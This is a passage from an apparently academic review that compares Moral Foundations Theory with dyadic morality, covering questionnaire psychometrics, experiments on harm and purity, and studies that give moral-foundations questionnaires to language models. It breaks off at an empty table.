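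The designers tested the vignettes on 616 Americans aged 18 to 40, in three groups. Each person saw 14 to 16 vignettes, rated each from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and picked the main reason from a list with one option per foundation. The designers kept a vignette only if at least 60% of its raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation.

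This is a sensible way to get clean items, but it limits what we can conclude from them. If a quarter of respondents had said that an impure act was wrong because of harm, the designers would have dropped the vignette. We therefore can't infer from the high agreement on the remaining purity vignettes how often people see harm in impure acts in general. The harm option also gave "causing pain to another" as an example, which would discourage anyone thinking of damage to the offender's own soul from choosing it.

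The set also includes violations of social norms as controls, such as drinking coffee with a spoon or wearing a large sun hat indoors. These averaged 0.2 for wrongness, compared with 2.0 for loyalty, the lowest of the foundations, and 2.8 for purity, the highest. One objection to the purity items is that they seem wrong only because they are strange. Respondents said they rarely came across either kind of violation, yet they hardly condemned the norm violations, so rarity isn't enough to make an act seem immoral. The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because a man having sex with a chicken is much stranger than a man drinking coffee with a spoon.

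In a second study, 416 attentive respondents rated every vignette, and the designers used factor analysis to find groups of vignettes that people tended to rate alike. Authority, loyalty and purity each formed a clear group, and the purity group included 14 of the 17 purity vignettes. The liberty group covered only coercion within families. The care vignettes split into two main groups, one for insults and another for cruelty to animals and some violence against people.

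A harm theorist could use that last result to argue that a separate factor may only show that some vignettes share a subject, since hardly anyone would conclude that people have one moral mechanism for insults and another for animals. An MFT researcher could answer that the purity vignettes formed a single factor even though they ranged from promiscuity to using a stranger's toothbrush. That's a fair reply, but those vignettes were all designed to be physically disgusting, so they have more in common than their topics suggest. The designers dropped vignettes that fell into the wrong group or into two groups, and recommended a final set of 90.

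### The MFQ's record in people

A good scale should be internally consistent: people who score high on one purity item should tend to score high on the others. Researchers often measure this with a coefficient called alpha, where 1 is the maximum and 0.70 is the conventional minimum. The MFQ's binding scales usually do well in American samples and its individualizing scales do worse. Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ and the MFQ-2 to the same 1,410 people, mostly Americans, and got these values:

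| Foundation | MFQ | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | equality 0.87, proportionality 0.78 |
| Loyalty | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Authority | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Purity | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The revision clearly helped with care and fairness but made no real difference to purity. Some of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because respondents will answer similar items consistently even if the scale covers only a small part of the concern. Several of the new care items nearly paraphrase one another, including two on whether compassion or caring for those who suffer is an important virtue, and four of the six equality items are about people having the same amount of money.

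Researchers also test whether the answers fall into five groups. They specify which items belong together and measure how well the resulting model reproduces the correlations in the data. One common measure, the comparative fit index (CFI), has a maximum of 1, and many researchers want at least 0.95. When the MFQ's developers published their main analysis in 2011, the five-factor model did better than simpler ones, but its CFI was only 0.824 in their sample of 26,014 Americans. Zakharin and Bates collected results for the full questionnaire from many later studies, and the best models had CFIs between 0.658 and 0.910.

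Some researchers found fewer than five factors. Harper and Rhodes surveyed 750 British respondents and thought the MFQ measured two factors, compassion and traditionalism, with liberty as a third if they added items for it. Another group found two dimensions, which differed between the United States and Australia. These results look more like a split between individualizing and binding foundations than like five separate foundations.

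Zakharin and Bates instead increased the number of foundations to seven, by splitting purity into purity and sanctity, and loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. They also added broader factors, including one for a general tendency to agree or to moralise. This model fitted well in their own data and in four other samples, with 11,496 people altogether. A model with more factors has more freedom to fit, but the replications suggest that this one was not just fitting noise. The number of foundations in the MFQ thus depends a good deal on the statistical model. The repeated failure of one-factor models is evidence against the idea that people differ only in how much morality they have, but TDM doesn't make that claim.

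### Comparing groups

Measurement invariance comes in degrees. At the lowest level, the same items belong together in every group. At the next level, metric invariance, each item is also related to its foundation equally strongly in every group. At the highest level, scalar invariance, people from different groups with the same level of concern also give the same answers on average, so researchers can compare the groups' averages.

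The MFQ has repeatedly failed these tests. In 2016, Davis and colleagues compared Black and White Americans and found metric but not scalar invariance. A difference between the groups' average scores might therefore come from the items, and language or nationality can't explain the failure. In 2017, Davis and other colleagues reported that the purity scale also worked differently for religious and non-religious people.

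The results across countries are less clear. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, used a short form of the MFQ in 30 societies. The five-factor model fitted well both in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and elsewhere. However, the links between items and foundations differed in strength, so people's scores were not strictly comparable although their answers had the same general structure. Iurino and Saucier, who analysed answers to a 20-item version from 8,055 people in 27 countries, were more pessimistic. An exploratory analysis gave five factors, but the items didn't group as the theory predicts, and the model fitted poorly. They concluded that the short MFQ couldn't support comparisons between countries.

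The MFQ did even worse when Atari, Graham and Morteza Dehghani compared Iranians with Americans, failing at all three levels. The researchers also had trouble translating some items, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural".

### What the MFQ-2 repaired

MFT's creators largely accepted these criticisms. Atari and colleagues write that critics had "rightly" attacked the MFQ's structure and consistency. They also say it was unclear whether the theory was at fault or the questionnaire, which its developers had built without input from many cultures. They built a new questionnaire to find out.

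The new questionnaire has 36 items, six for each of six foundations, chosen from 116 candidates in a series of studies in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China and then in 19 further countries. The relevance half of the old questionnaire was dropped because it lowered consistency and some researchers had misused it. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The new version also leaves out the item about God. In the 19 countries, every scale had a reliability of at least 0.73 on omega, a coefficient similar to alpha. The new questionnaire explained 37% of the variation in related measures, such as religiosity and support for redistribution, compared with 30% for the old one.

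The structure also improved, but how much depends on the test. The CFI was 0.979 in an analysis that let items relate to several foundations. It was 0.896 when each item could relate only to its own foundation, as the scoring assumes, which is better than most results for the MFQ but still below 0.95.

To check invariance, the researchers measured the share of item parameters that differed noticeably between countries and treated up to 25% as acceptable. On the measure relevant to comparing averages, the share was 5.3% for care, 16.7% for authority, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. They advise caution when comparing purity averages between countries, which matters because purity also had the strongest correlation (0.43) with cultural distance from the United States. Egyptians averaged 4.19 on purity and the Irish 2.51. The items alone are unlikely to explain a gap that big, but we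 can't be sure of its true size.

Another weakness of the purity scale is that only three of its six items were strongly related to the purity factor. Those three concern chastity, virginity until marriage, and unease about someone's harmless sexual fetish. The items on natural medicine and foul language were only weakly related to it, and the item about treating the body as a temple was more closely related to authority. A high score may therefore reflect strict views about sex more than a general concern with degradation. In the sample of 1,410, purity scores correlated 0.72 with religiosity and 0.73 with right-wing authoritarianism, but only 0.40 with sensitivity to disgust.

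They also correlated 0.43 with a measure of psychopathy, which is hard to explain if the scale simply measures a moral concern. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises a score, so part of the explanation may be that some people agree with almost anything. Equality scores also correlated positively with psychopathy.

The MFQ-2 also cast doubt on the division into individualizing and binding foundations. In old MFQ data from 262,629 Americans, care and fairness were almost completely separate from the binding foundations. With the new questionnaire, all six foundations formed a single cluster in 16 of the 19 countries. Care and equality stood apart from the rest only in Ireland and New Zealand, while in Peru equality grouped with purity. Atari and colleagues conclude that this division depends on culture. Other researchers are still testing the questionnaire. Wild, Fobi and Möhring have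 examined its structure among trainee teachers in Ghana, and *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a registered plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people.

### Why the questionnaires can't choose between the theories

Atari and colleagues argue that differences between countries support pluralism, because people vary in how much they endorse each foundation and in how the foundations relate to one another. The theory of dyadic morality (TDM) is also consistent with these data.

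A factor analysis can find separate purity and loyalty factors even if everyone condemns acts purely in proportion to the harm they perceive. For example, some people may believe in souls and see harm in promiscuity, pornography and blasphemy, while others may think their country is in danger and see harm in desertion and flag-burning. If the two beliefs don't always go together, ratings of the first set of acts will correlate more with one another than with ratings of the second set, and the analysis will separate them into two factors. Better reliability and better fit wouldn't rule this out, because they show that people's answers fall into groups but not what produces the answers.

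Finding that all the items form one factor would not show that perceived harm is the reason either. The same result could occur because some people tend to agree with statements or are stricter about morals in general.

Because the researchers assigned every item to a foundation beforehand, the questionnaires leave out information about how respondents themselves see each act. MFQ respondents aren't told which items belong to purity or asked whether they see a victim. MFV respondents do give a reason, but only one, so someone who thinks an act is wrong because it is degrading and therefore damaging has to leave out part of her reason. Her care score can't fill the gap, because it measures how much she cares about suffering in general, not whether she sees any in a particular act.

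Researchers could fill part of the gap by collecting harm ratings for each vignette and checking whether the purity factor still appears when they control for those ratings.

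## Experiments that test harm against separate foundations

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people who condemn an impure act also see a victim in it, which questionnaires don't show. If TDM is right, people who condemn an act should see harm in it even when the story says there is none, and the amount they see should predict how strongly they condemn it. If MFT is right, judgments about purity should differ from judgments about harm in some way that isn't due to the particular examples used. Experiments have supported both predictions fairly well, which is one reason the dispute continues.

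### Julie and Mark

In 2000 Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about several stories. In one, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, are on holiday in France and decide to have sex once, out of curiosity. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK and then played devil's advocate, reminding anyone who mentioned harm that the story had ruled it out.

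At the start, 20% of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others dropped one reason after another and finally said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Haidt took this as support for his view that people judge first and find reasons afterward. If he is right, perceived harm can't be what sustains the judgment, because people keep condemning the act after they give up their claims of harm.

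This is a lot to conclude from 31 interviews that the researchers never published in a journal. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* advise looking for replications before relying on the interviews. The notes also quote a follow-up in which Haidt and Bjorklund gave participants a second mental task during the interview. This made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments, as one would expect if their reasons didn't produce the judgments. But the second task might also have made it harder for participants to describe a harm they still perceived.

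Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) made the most thorough attempt to repeat the finding, in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the siblings' relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them and those close to them (20).

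The researchers then ran a version of Haidt's interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. Nineteen of the 21 heard a rebuttal, which ended with the claim that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from a list of possible harms fell from about 2 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt that it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's standards. But when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Most of those who had to explain the contradiction said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

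This is good evidence that Haidt's interview can't distinguish people who have no reasons from people who have stopped giving them. It's weaker evidence that people condemn the siblings because they expect harm, since five of the seven students who had no objection also expected bad consequences. Doubts about the relationship separated the two groups much better. Of the 21 critics, 19 had such doubts, compared with one of the other seven. A harm theorist could plausibly say that the critics expected worse consequences and that a yes-or-no question can't measure the difference, but seven people are too few to tell whether this is right.

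In their third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester and used a stricter test of dumbfounding. To qualify, a student had to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, agree that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone, and still condemn the siblings. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them had said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. Only the fourth, a man, stuck to his verdict and was puzzled. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, which is a little unfair to Haidt because only 14 students could have qualified. But even 1 in 14 is far below the 68% who never accepted the act in Haidt's interviews.

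### Whether this helps the harm account

The students' beliefs about the siblings' relationship also predicted their verdicts, but disgust did not after the researchers controlled for those beliefs. TDM predicts this result. The result conflicts with a 1993 study by Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, in which people's feelings predicted their condemnation of harmless wrongs better than their ratings of harm did.

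However, Royzman and his colleagues wanted to show that people have reasons for their moral judgments, and the researchers accepted reasons unrelated to harm. Ten of the 21 critics in the interviews appealed to a rule, for example by saying that incest is inherently immoral. In the third study, 42% of the students agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. When the researchers asked these students why, about 71% of the reasons referred to bad consequences for people in general. Under TDM, those reasons can count as perceived harm, but the remaining answers are harder to classify that way.

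MFT does not depend on dumbfounding either. Someone who condemns an act as disloyal or degrading has a reason, and an interviewer doesn't answer it by repeating that nobody got hurt. Royzman and his colleagues gave 26 students a story from the 1993 study in which a woman cuts up an old flag to clean her bathroom. Only 27% called the act morally wrong, and they cited respect for the nation's history and symbols. In the 1993 study, better-off Philadelphians mostly excused the flag-cutting, and even sex with a dead chicken, as long as they thought nobody else suffered. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, condemned both. Evidence from American undergraduates therefore comes from the people least likely to have the concerns that MFT adds to harm.

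### Victims seen in a hurry

In 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested whether people invent victims to justify a moral verdict. If they do, they should see fewer victims when they have less time to think. Participants were asked whether there were victims in harmless wrongs, such as having sex with a corpse or watching animals mate in order to become aroused. Those who had to answer quickly saw victims at least as readily as those who could take their time. In the article's other studies, thinking about harmless wrongs brought harm to mind and led people to perceive more suffering afterwards.

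These results are evidence against slow, deliberate rationalisation, but they don't show that people perceive a victim before they judge an act wrong. People can classify an act as immoral in under a second, so even under a tight time limit they could feel that something is wrong and then infer a victim. The article's subtitle, "from sin to suffering", also describes the process in that order.

If perceived harm explains the verdict, changing how much harm people perceive should change their verdict. Another group of researchers tested this with stories like Julie and Mark's by drawing participants' attention to harms that could have happened but didn't. Participants then judged the acts more severely. So perceived harm contributes to the condemnation of harmless wrongs, though the experiment doesn't show how much condemnation would remain without it.

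Researchers have had a similar argument about genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin reported that most opponents were "absolutely opposed", meaning they would reject it whatever the consequences. *No absolutism here* (2016) reports that, in the same data, perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did, even among these absolutists, who were also somewhat more sensitive to consequences than other people. This is a good reason to doubt people who say that harm has nothing to do with their judgment. But their harm ratings are not much more trustworthy, because someone who already hates the idea of modified tomatoes will probably rate them as dangerous.

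### Impure or just odd

Gray and Jonathan Keeney tested the objection about strangeness and severity in 2015. Researchers had used murder and abuse as examples of harm, and eating dogs and having sex with chickens as examples of impurity. In their first two studies, Gray and Keeney found that the usual impurity examples were both weirder and less severe than the harm examples.

One finding that Gray and Keeney re-examined came from Uhlmann and Zhu, whose participants found it harder to justify condemning a harmless but offensive act than a harmful one, but easier to justify condemning the person who did it. Uhlmann and Zhu explain this partly by how much such acts reveal about a person. Gray and Keeney thought that weirdness could account for the pattern without any special role for purity. Breaking into a neighbour's house and gluing all her spoons together isn't impure, but it reveals more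 about a person's character than punching a colleague, which an ordinary person might do on a terrible day.

Jesse Graham replied in the same journal that this explained away too much. Showing that purity examples are odder doesn't show that oddness produces every difference researchers have found. On the SPSP blog, he, Haidt and Peter Ditto also complained that Gray's group tests a version of MFT with strictly separate modules, although Haidt and Joseph had made modules optional by 2007. If they describe the theory correctly, an experiment in which harm and purity judgments share some processing doesn't refute it.

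The choice of examples also matters for a statistical reason, as Theriault and Young (2018) explain. Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 people four stories about harm and four about impurity, then averages the answers within each set. With so many people, she can be confident about how people in general judge those eight stories. But she learns little about harm and impurity in general, because four other impure acts might have given a different result. To generalise, she has to treat the stories as a sample too and account for how much they vary. By this standard, the findings about Julie and Mark apply only to that one story. The problem affects Gray's four or five examples of harmless wrongs just as much as Haidt's.

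### When more is worse

Rottman and Young (2019) give the best answer to the charge of oddness. They varied the dose of each act instead of comparing it with a completely different act. In three studies with 426 adults, they described violations as happening occasionally or regularly, or as involving a small or large amount, using the same wording for harm and purity. People judged harmful acts much more severely at the higher dose. For impure acts, such as sacrilege or deviant sex, the dose made considerably less difference, and judgments depended more on whether the act had happened at all.

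If people condemn impure acts in proportion to the harm they see, it is surprising that their judgments hardly respond to the magnitude of the act, since doing more damage to one's soul ought to be worse than doing less. One possible reply from a harm theorist is that weird acts are weird at any magnitude, so increasing it makes little difference. A later experiment tested this by including acts that were both weird and harmful. Participants condemned these more as the magnitude increased, as they did with ordinary harms, but their judgments of impure acts again hardly changed, so weirdness doesn't explain the difference.

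The other reply is that some people may see spiritual damage as all or nothing. A believer may think that a single act of sacrilege defiles the soul completely, so a second can't do much more. Researchers could check this by asking people how harmful each dose seems. If perceived harm stays flat along with condemnation, the result fits TDM. If people see more harm at the higher dose but don't condemn it more, TDM has a serious problem. Until someone collects those ratings, the dose experiments are the strongest behavioural evidence that purity judgments work differently.

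### Acts done to oneself

TDM's template has two roles, so acts without a second person are a natural test of it. In 2017 James Dungan, Alek Chakroff and Liane Young compared acts that people do to themselves with acts they do to others. In their first study, the effect on the offender mattered relatively more for impure acts than for harmful ones. They found the same pattern in two further studies, which covered a wide range of violations of varying severity.

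In the third study, participants also rated how harmful and how impure the acts were. Harm ratings predicted moral judgment whether people acted on themselves or on someone else. Impurity ratings predicted it better for acts done to oneself than for acts done to others. For example, how degrading it seems to eat something should affect our judgment of a man more if he eats it himself than if he forces his brother to eat it.

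A pluralist can argue that impurity matters most where an act least fits the model of an agent harming a victim, as we'd expect if purity rules exist to regulate how people treat their own bodies. Gray's side can reply that harm predicted judgment in all cases, including those with no second person, where only the offender's own body or soul could be the victim.

Other studies have also found that harm is not the only appraisal that predicts wrongness. When researchers asked participants about several features of an act, injustice strongly predicted how wrong they judged it, and impurity and disrespect for authority also contributed substantially. These results are evidence against the view that perceived harm fully explains moral judgment, but they are not conclusive, because ratings are imprecise. Reading two imprecise thermometers gives a better estimate of a room's temperature than reading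 one, although both measure the same thing. Similarly, impurity ratings might improve a prediction because they capture some perceived harm that the harm ratings missed. They might also capture the negative feeling that TDM already includes as an element of moral judgment.

### Nine meanings of purity

Gray and his colleagues made a more radical argument in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2023). They reviewed how researchers had used the idea of purity and counted about nine different meanings, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argued that these meanings have little in common except that none involves obvious harm to another person. If so, purity is a label for whatever is left after researchers set aside the clear cases of harm, and a leftover category is unlikely to have its own mental mechanism.

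The complaint that purity is too broad has some merit. Eating a dead dog and skipping a prayer are very different acts, and the MFQ-2's purity scale has the same problem, since its items on chastity and natural medicine are only loosely related. But purity could exist even if researchers have defined it badly. If purity examples had nothing in common, it would be odd for dose to matter so little across them. The complaint about breadth also applies to TDM's idea of a patient, though Gray can answer that all his patients fit one structure. A pluralist might reply that all nine meanings of purity involve degrading something that people ought to keep clean or sacred.

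### Liberals and conservatives

In 2015, Schein and Gray responded to MFT's account of politics with a series of studies called *The Unifying Moral Dyad*. They reported that harm was the most accessible and most important moral concern for both liberals and conservatives, and that people's judgments about other concerns overlapped heavily with their judgments about harm. They concluded that earlier research had exaggerated the moral differences between the two groups. In an article for SPSP, they also offer what they admit is only an anecdote. After they made this argument in the New York Times, a Southern Baptist preacher thanked them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because its members thought it was harmful.

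The preacher's email illustrates what the studies can and can't show. It makes it hard to claim that conservatives who oppose gay marriage see no harm in it. But his congregation believes that scripture forbids gay marriage, and would presumably expect anything scripture forbids to be harmful. Haidt's side can also accept that harm comes first for everyone, since it claims only that conservatives have other concerns as well.

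If liberals and conservatives use the same template, something else must explain why they disagree. Jake Womick, Gray and their colleagues propose that the two sides hold different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm. In eight studies, the researchers measured these assumptions for four groups of possible victims: the environment, marginalised people ("the othered"), the powerful, and the divine. Liberals tended to see the environment and marginalised people as very vulnerable and the powerful and the divine as hardly vulnerable at all. Conservatives saw smaller differences between the groups. These assumptions helped to explain disagreements about abortion, immigration, policing, pollution and sacrilege.

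This advances the harm account by partly answering the complaint that TDM can't predict who will see harm where. If we know that a woman considers God and the Bible vulnerable, we can predict, without asking her about sacrilege, that she will condemn it. It's less clear that vulnerability explains her view. Someone who cares about purity may simply be expressing that concern when she calls the Bible vulnerable on a questionnaire about harm. People may also see the environment as fragile because they already disapprove of polluters. To show that assumptions about vulnerability shape moral judgments, researchers would need to change how vulnerable something seems and then see whether people's judgments change too.

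### Brain scans

Two groups have looked for the foundations in the brain. Both showed people the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) while a scanner tracked blood oxygen, a rough indicator of which areas are active. For comparison, they also used the MFV's vignettes about breaches of social norms, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

Khoudary and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns of brain activity that distinguished the kinds of violation. The patterns for moral violations differed clearly from those for breaches of social norms. Those for purity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness differed to some extent from those for the other foundations, and purity violations were repeatedly associated with activity in the amygdala, an area involved in emotion. The results for authority didn't resemble those for loyalty and purity, the other two binding foundations. The researchers called their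 results partial evidence for modules in the brain.

Hopp and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 64 people. All the foundations produced more activity on average than social norms did in regions that people use to think about what others believe, want and feel. A program trained to recognise finer patterns of activity across the cortex could tell the foundations apart. The participants' political views also affected how their brains responded to the different foundations.

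These results can be read as supporting both theories. TDM's template consists of two minds, so the theory predicts that the brain regions used for thinking about minds will respond to every moral violation, and they did. MFT predicts that different moral concerns will produce different patterns of brain activity and that people's politics will affect those patterns, which also happened.

Neither result is very hard for the other side to explain. MFT doesn't deny that people think about an offender's intentions when they judge him, and a man drinking coffee with a spoon gives us little reason to wonder what he intends. The finer patterns raise the same doubt as the factor analyses did, because vignettes for one foundation may simply share a subject. The authority vignettes are full of parents, bosses and teachers, and all the purity vignettes contain something physically disgusting. Even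 if every judgment depended on perceived harm, the brain would still have to represent who did what to whom. (Researchers face the same difficulty when they find moral categories in the internal activity of language models.)

A more informative study would ask each participant how harmful and how disgusting each vignette seems. Researchers could then compare purity and loyalty violations that the same person rates equally on both. If the patterns still differed and also predicted how severely people judged the acts, that would be much better evidence for separate foundations.

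### Whether the two sides are arguing about the same thing

Bree Beal argued in *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?* (2020) that monists and pluralists are disputing different things. The experiments give this criticism some support. Haidt's side mostly describes which concerns people are prepared to moralise, while Gray's side describes how people picture an act once they see it as immoral. Landy made a similar point about MFT and Turiel. Someone could be born ready to care about loyalty and still think of a traitor as hurting his country.

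The two sides sounded further apart at first. In an early commentary, Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) wrote that Gray and his colleagues were "absolutely right" to give perceiving minds a central role, but that their most controversial claims were "almost assuredly wrong". They meant this partly as praise, because they thought a provocative mistake could be good for the field. Schein and Gray later conceded that the early claims had gone beyond the evidence. Haidt's side treats modules as optional, and Gray's side accepts norms, feelings and a plurality of values, so much of the remaining disagreement is about emphasis.

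But part of the dispute remains despite Beal's criticism. MFT's defenders think that degradation or betrayal can make an act seem immoral without any perception of harm, and Schein and Gray deny this. So they predict different things about a person who finds an act degrading but sees no harm in it.

### Which comes first

Almost everyone who condemns a supposedly harmless wrong sees harm in it. Haidt and other pluralists used to treat this perceived harm as an excuse that people abandon under questioning, but the evidence is now against that. People who condemned Julie and Mark, the siblings in Haidt's incest scenario, still believed the act was harmful after they stopped saying so.

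The harm ratings don't show that the students condemned the siblings' act because they thought it was harmful. In Royzman's third study, the students gave their verdict four weeks before they answered the questions about harm. Some may have decided that the siblings would suffer because they had already decided that the siblings had done wrong, a process called dyadic completion. Royzman and his colleagues grant that this is possible. Controlling for disgust or politics doesn't rule it out, because the verdict itself could be raising the harm ratings.

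Schein and Gray accept that people can learn that an act is wrong simply by being told so. Suppose a girl's parents tell her that eating pork is wrong but never say why. By twenty, she believes that pork damages the soul, and she condemns people who eat it. In a survey of her congregation, perceived harm would predict condemnation almost perfectly, even though her condemnation came before her belief about harm. Defenders of TDM can argue that the perceived harm now sustains her judgment. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that perceived harm produced the judgment, and a survey can't establish either.

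Experiments that change perceived harm directly are more convincing. They show that perceived harm affects how wrong people judge an act to be, both for invented verbs and for stories like that of the siblings Julie and Mark. But they don't show that people must perceive harm to condemn an act. To test that, researchers would have to convince people who condemn an impure act that it is harmless, then see whether they still condemn it. Haidt's interviewers thought they had done this in 2000. Royzman and his colleagues tried much the same arguments on students who objected to what the siblings did, and none of the students believed them.

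## What happens when language models answer the foundations questionnaires

Psychologists can ask people who condemn an impure act whether they see a victim in it, but researchers who give language models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), its revision (MFQ-2) or the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) have mostly collected only ratings. They compare a model's average ratings with people's and call the result its moral profile. These profiles share some features but depend a lot on how researchers ask the questions.

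### From an item to a score

To have a model rate the frozen-chicken sentence, a researcher sends the model the sentence and the MFV's 0-to-4 scale and asks for only a number. She usually starts a new conversation for each item so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Models' answers vary at random, so most researchers ask each question more than once. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked each MFQ question 50 times and took the most common answer. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked most of his models each question ten times and took the average. These methods can give different results. If a model answered 2 in 26 of 50 attempts and 4 in the other 24, its most common answer would be 2 but its average would be 2.96.

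Where a developer let him see how probable each answer was, Kirgis didn't need to repeat the question. He took the three most probable ratings, multiplied each rating (s) by its probability (p), and added the results to get an expected score:

E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

Suppose a model gives the chicken sentence a 3 with probability 0.6, a 2 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.05. The expected score is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05 = 2.6. But the three probabilities add up to only 0.95, so the formula in effect counts the missing 0.05 as a rating of 0. Dividing by 0.95 corrects this and gives 2.74. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) avoid the problem by rescaling the probabilities of all the permitted digits to sum to one.

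The error is probably small. If the top three ratings have 99% of the probability, the score is 1% too low. But Kirgis could use the formula only for xAI's models and some of OpenAI's, so any error makes those models look slightly more lenient than the others on every foundation.

### The early studies

In 2022 Fraser and colleagues gave the MFQ to Delphi, a model trained specifically to make commonsense moral judgments. The same year, Simmons described what he called moral mimicry. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this as models fitting their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the prompt's writer and showing no stable framework of their own.

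Abdulhai and colleagues tested general-purpose models (several versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM) and compared their scores with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in American, South Korean and anonymous online samples. Most models scored closest to a conservative group. The exception was the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had probably trained further on human feedback, which scored closest to moderate South Koreans.

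Later studies mostly report a liberal slant, so the conservative result now looks odd. Part of the explanation may be that conservatives give similar weight to all five foundations. A model that rates all the items similarly, because it hardly responds to their content, will therefore look more conservative than liberal.

The same researchers tested whether a model's profile affects what it does. They searched for prompts that made GPT-3 emphasise one foundation, then asked it to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave 39% less with the prompt that emphasised care than with the one that emphasised loyalty. So the prompts changed its behaviour, but not in the direction we'd expect from someone who cares more about suffering.

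Two studies from 2024 used both the MFQ and the MFV. Ji and colleagues turned them into a benchmark, MoralBench, which measures how far a model's answers deviate from people's. This kind of benchmark counts the human average as correct, so a model scores lower if it objects to cruelty more than most people do. Nunes and colleagues found that models' answers to the two questionnaires didn't match well, and asked in their title whether models are "moral hypocrites". A model might, for example, endorse loyalty in general but rate disloyal acts as barely wrong.

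People can be inconsistent in this way too, since the MFQ covers general principles and the MFV covers particular acts. But the mismatch still makes a model's MFQ score a poor guide to how it will judge a particular case.

### How 21 models rated the vignettes

Kirgis made the broadest comparison between models and people on the MFV. He tested 21 models from six developers, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, on 116 vignettes. For each vignette he subtracted the average human rating from the model's rating, then averaged these differences by foundation and developer.

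The models ranked the foundations by severity in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less wrong. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty in the loyalty vignettes, and that developers train models to value honesty, but he didn't test this.

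Most models rated the control vignettes about breaches of social norms close to zero, so they weren't rating everything as wrong. The models from Meta and xAI rated these breaches at least as severely as people did.

Kirgis also reports that models move away from the human average as they become more capable. He plotted each respondent as a point using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which answers vary most. The first direction mostly reflected loyalty, and the second roughly set purity against fairness and liberty. The newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far from the human average, while smaller and older models were nearer to it, as were those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

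This trend is the least secure of Kirgis's results. He reads it off the plot, and newer models tend to be more capable, better trained and different in other ways, so we can't tell from the plot which of these matters. His appendix also describes an analysis of 16 sets of answers to 100 questions, which doesn't match the 21 models and 116 vignettes in the rest of the article. The human point is uncertain as well, because only about thirty people rated each vignette and none of them was over 40, although Kirgis calls the sample nationally representative.

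He then correlated the models' average scores to check whether the foundations were related as MFT predicts. Loyalty, authority and purity, the binding foundations, were correlated with one another, as predicted. But care and fairness, the two individualizing foundations, were only weakly correlated. Care was strongly correlated with both purity and authority, so the models that judged cruelty more harshly also tended to judge degradation and disobedience more harshly.

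Kirgis thinks this is because every developer tries to prevent toxic output, whatever else it values. That would explain why a model trained more heavily against toxicity rates both insults and sexual oddities as very wrong, but it's less clear why it would also rate a teenager breaking her curfew as wrong. Care and fairness ratings weren't correlated, which counts against the simpler explanation that some models are stricter than others. It's hard to say more from 21 models, many of them closely related.

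Kirgis also measured how much the models used each foundation's vocabulary in the comments they gave with their ratings. xAI's models used less care and fairness vocabulary than OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, which is consistent with their ratings. This is some evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary, although a model writes its comment after its rating and may just produce text that fits it.

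*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) supports part of this picture. The three models it tested, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored higher than a group of people on fairness and liberty.

### Models' profiles on the MFQ

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models, asking each question ten times. The table shows some of their results on a scale from 0 to 5. The first row gives politically moderate Americans' scores from the MFQ's scoring sheet, divided by six to match that scale.

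| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
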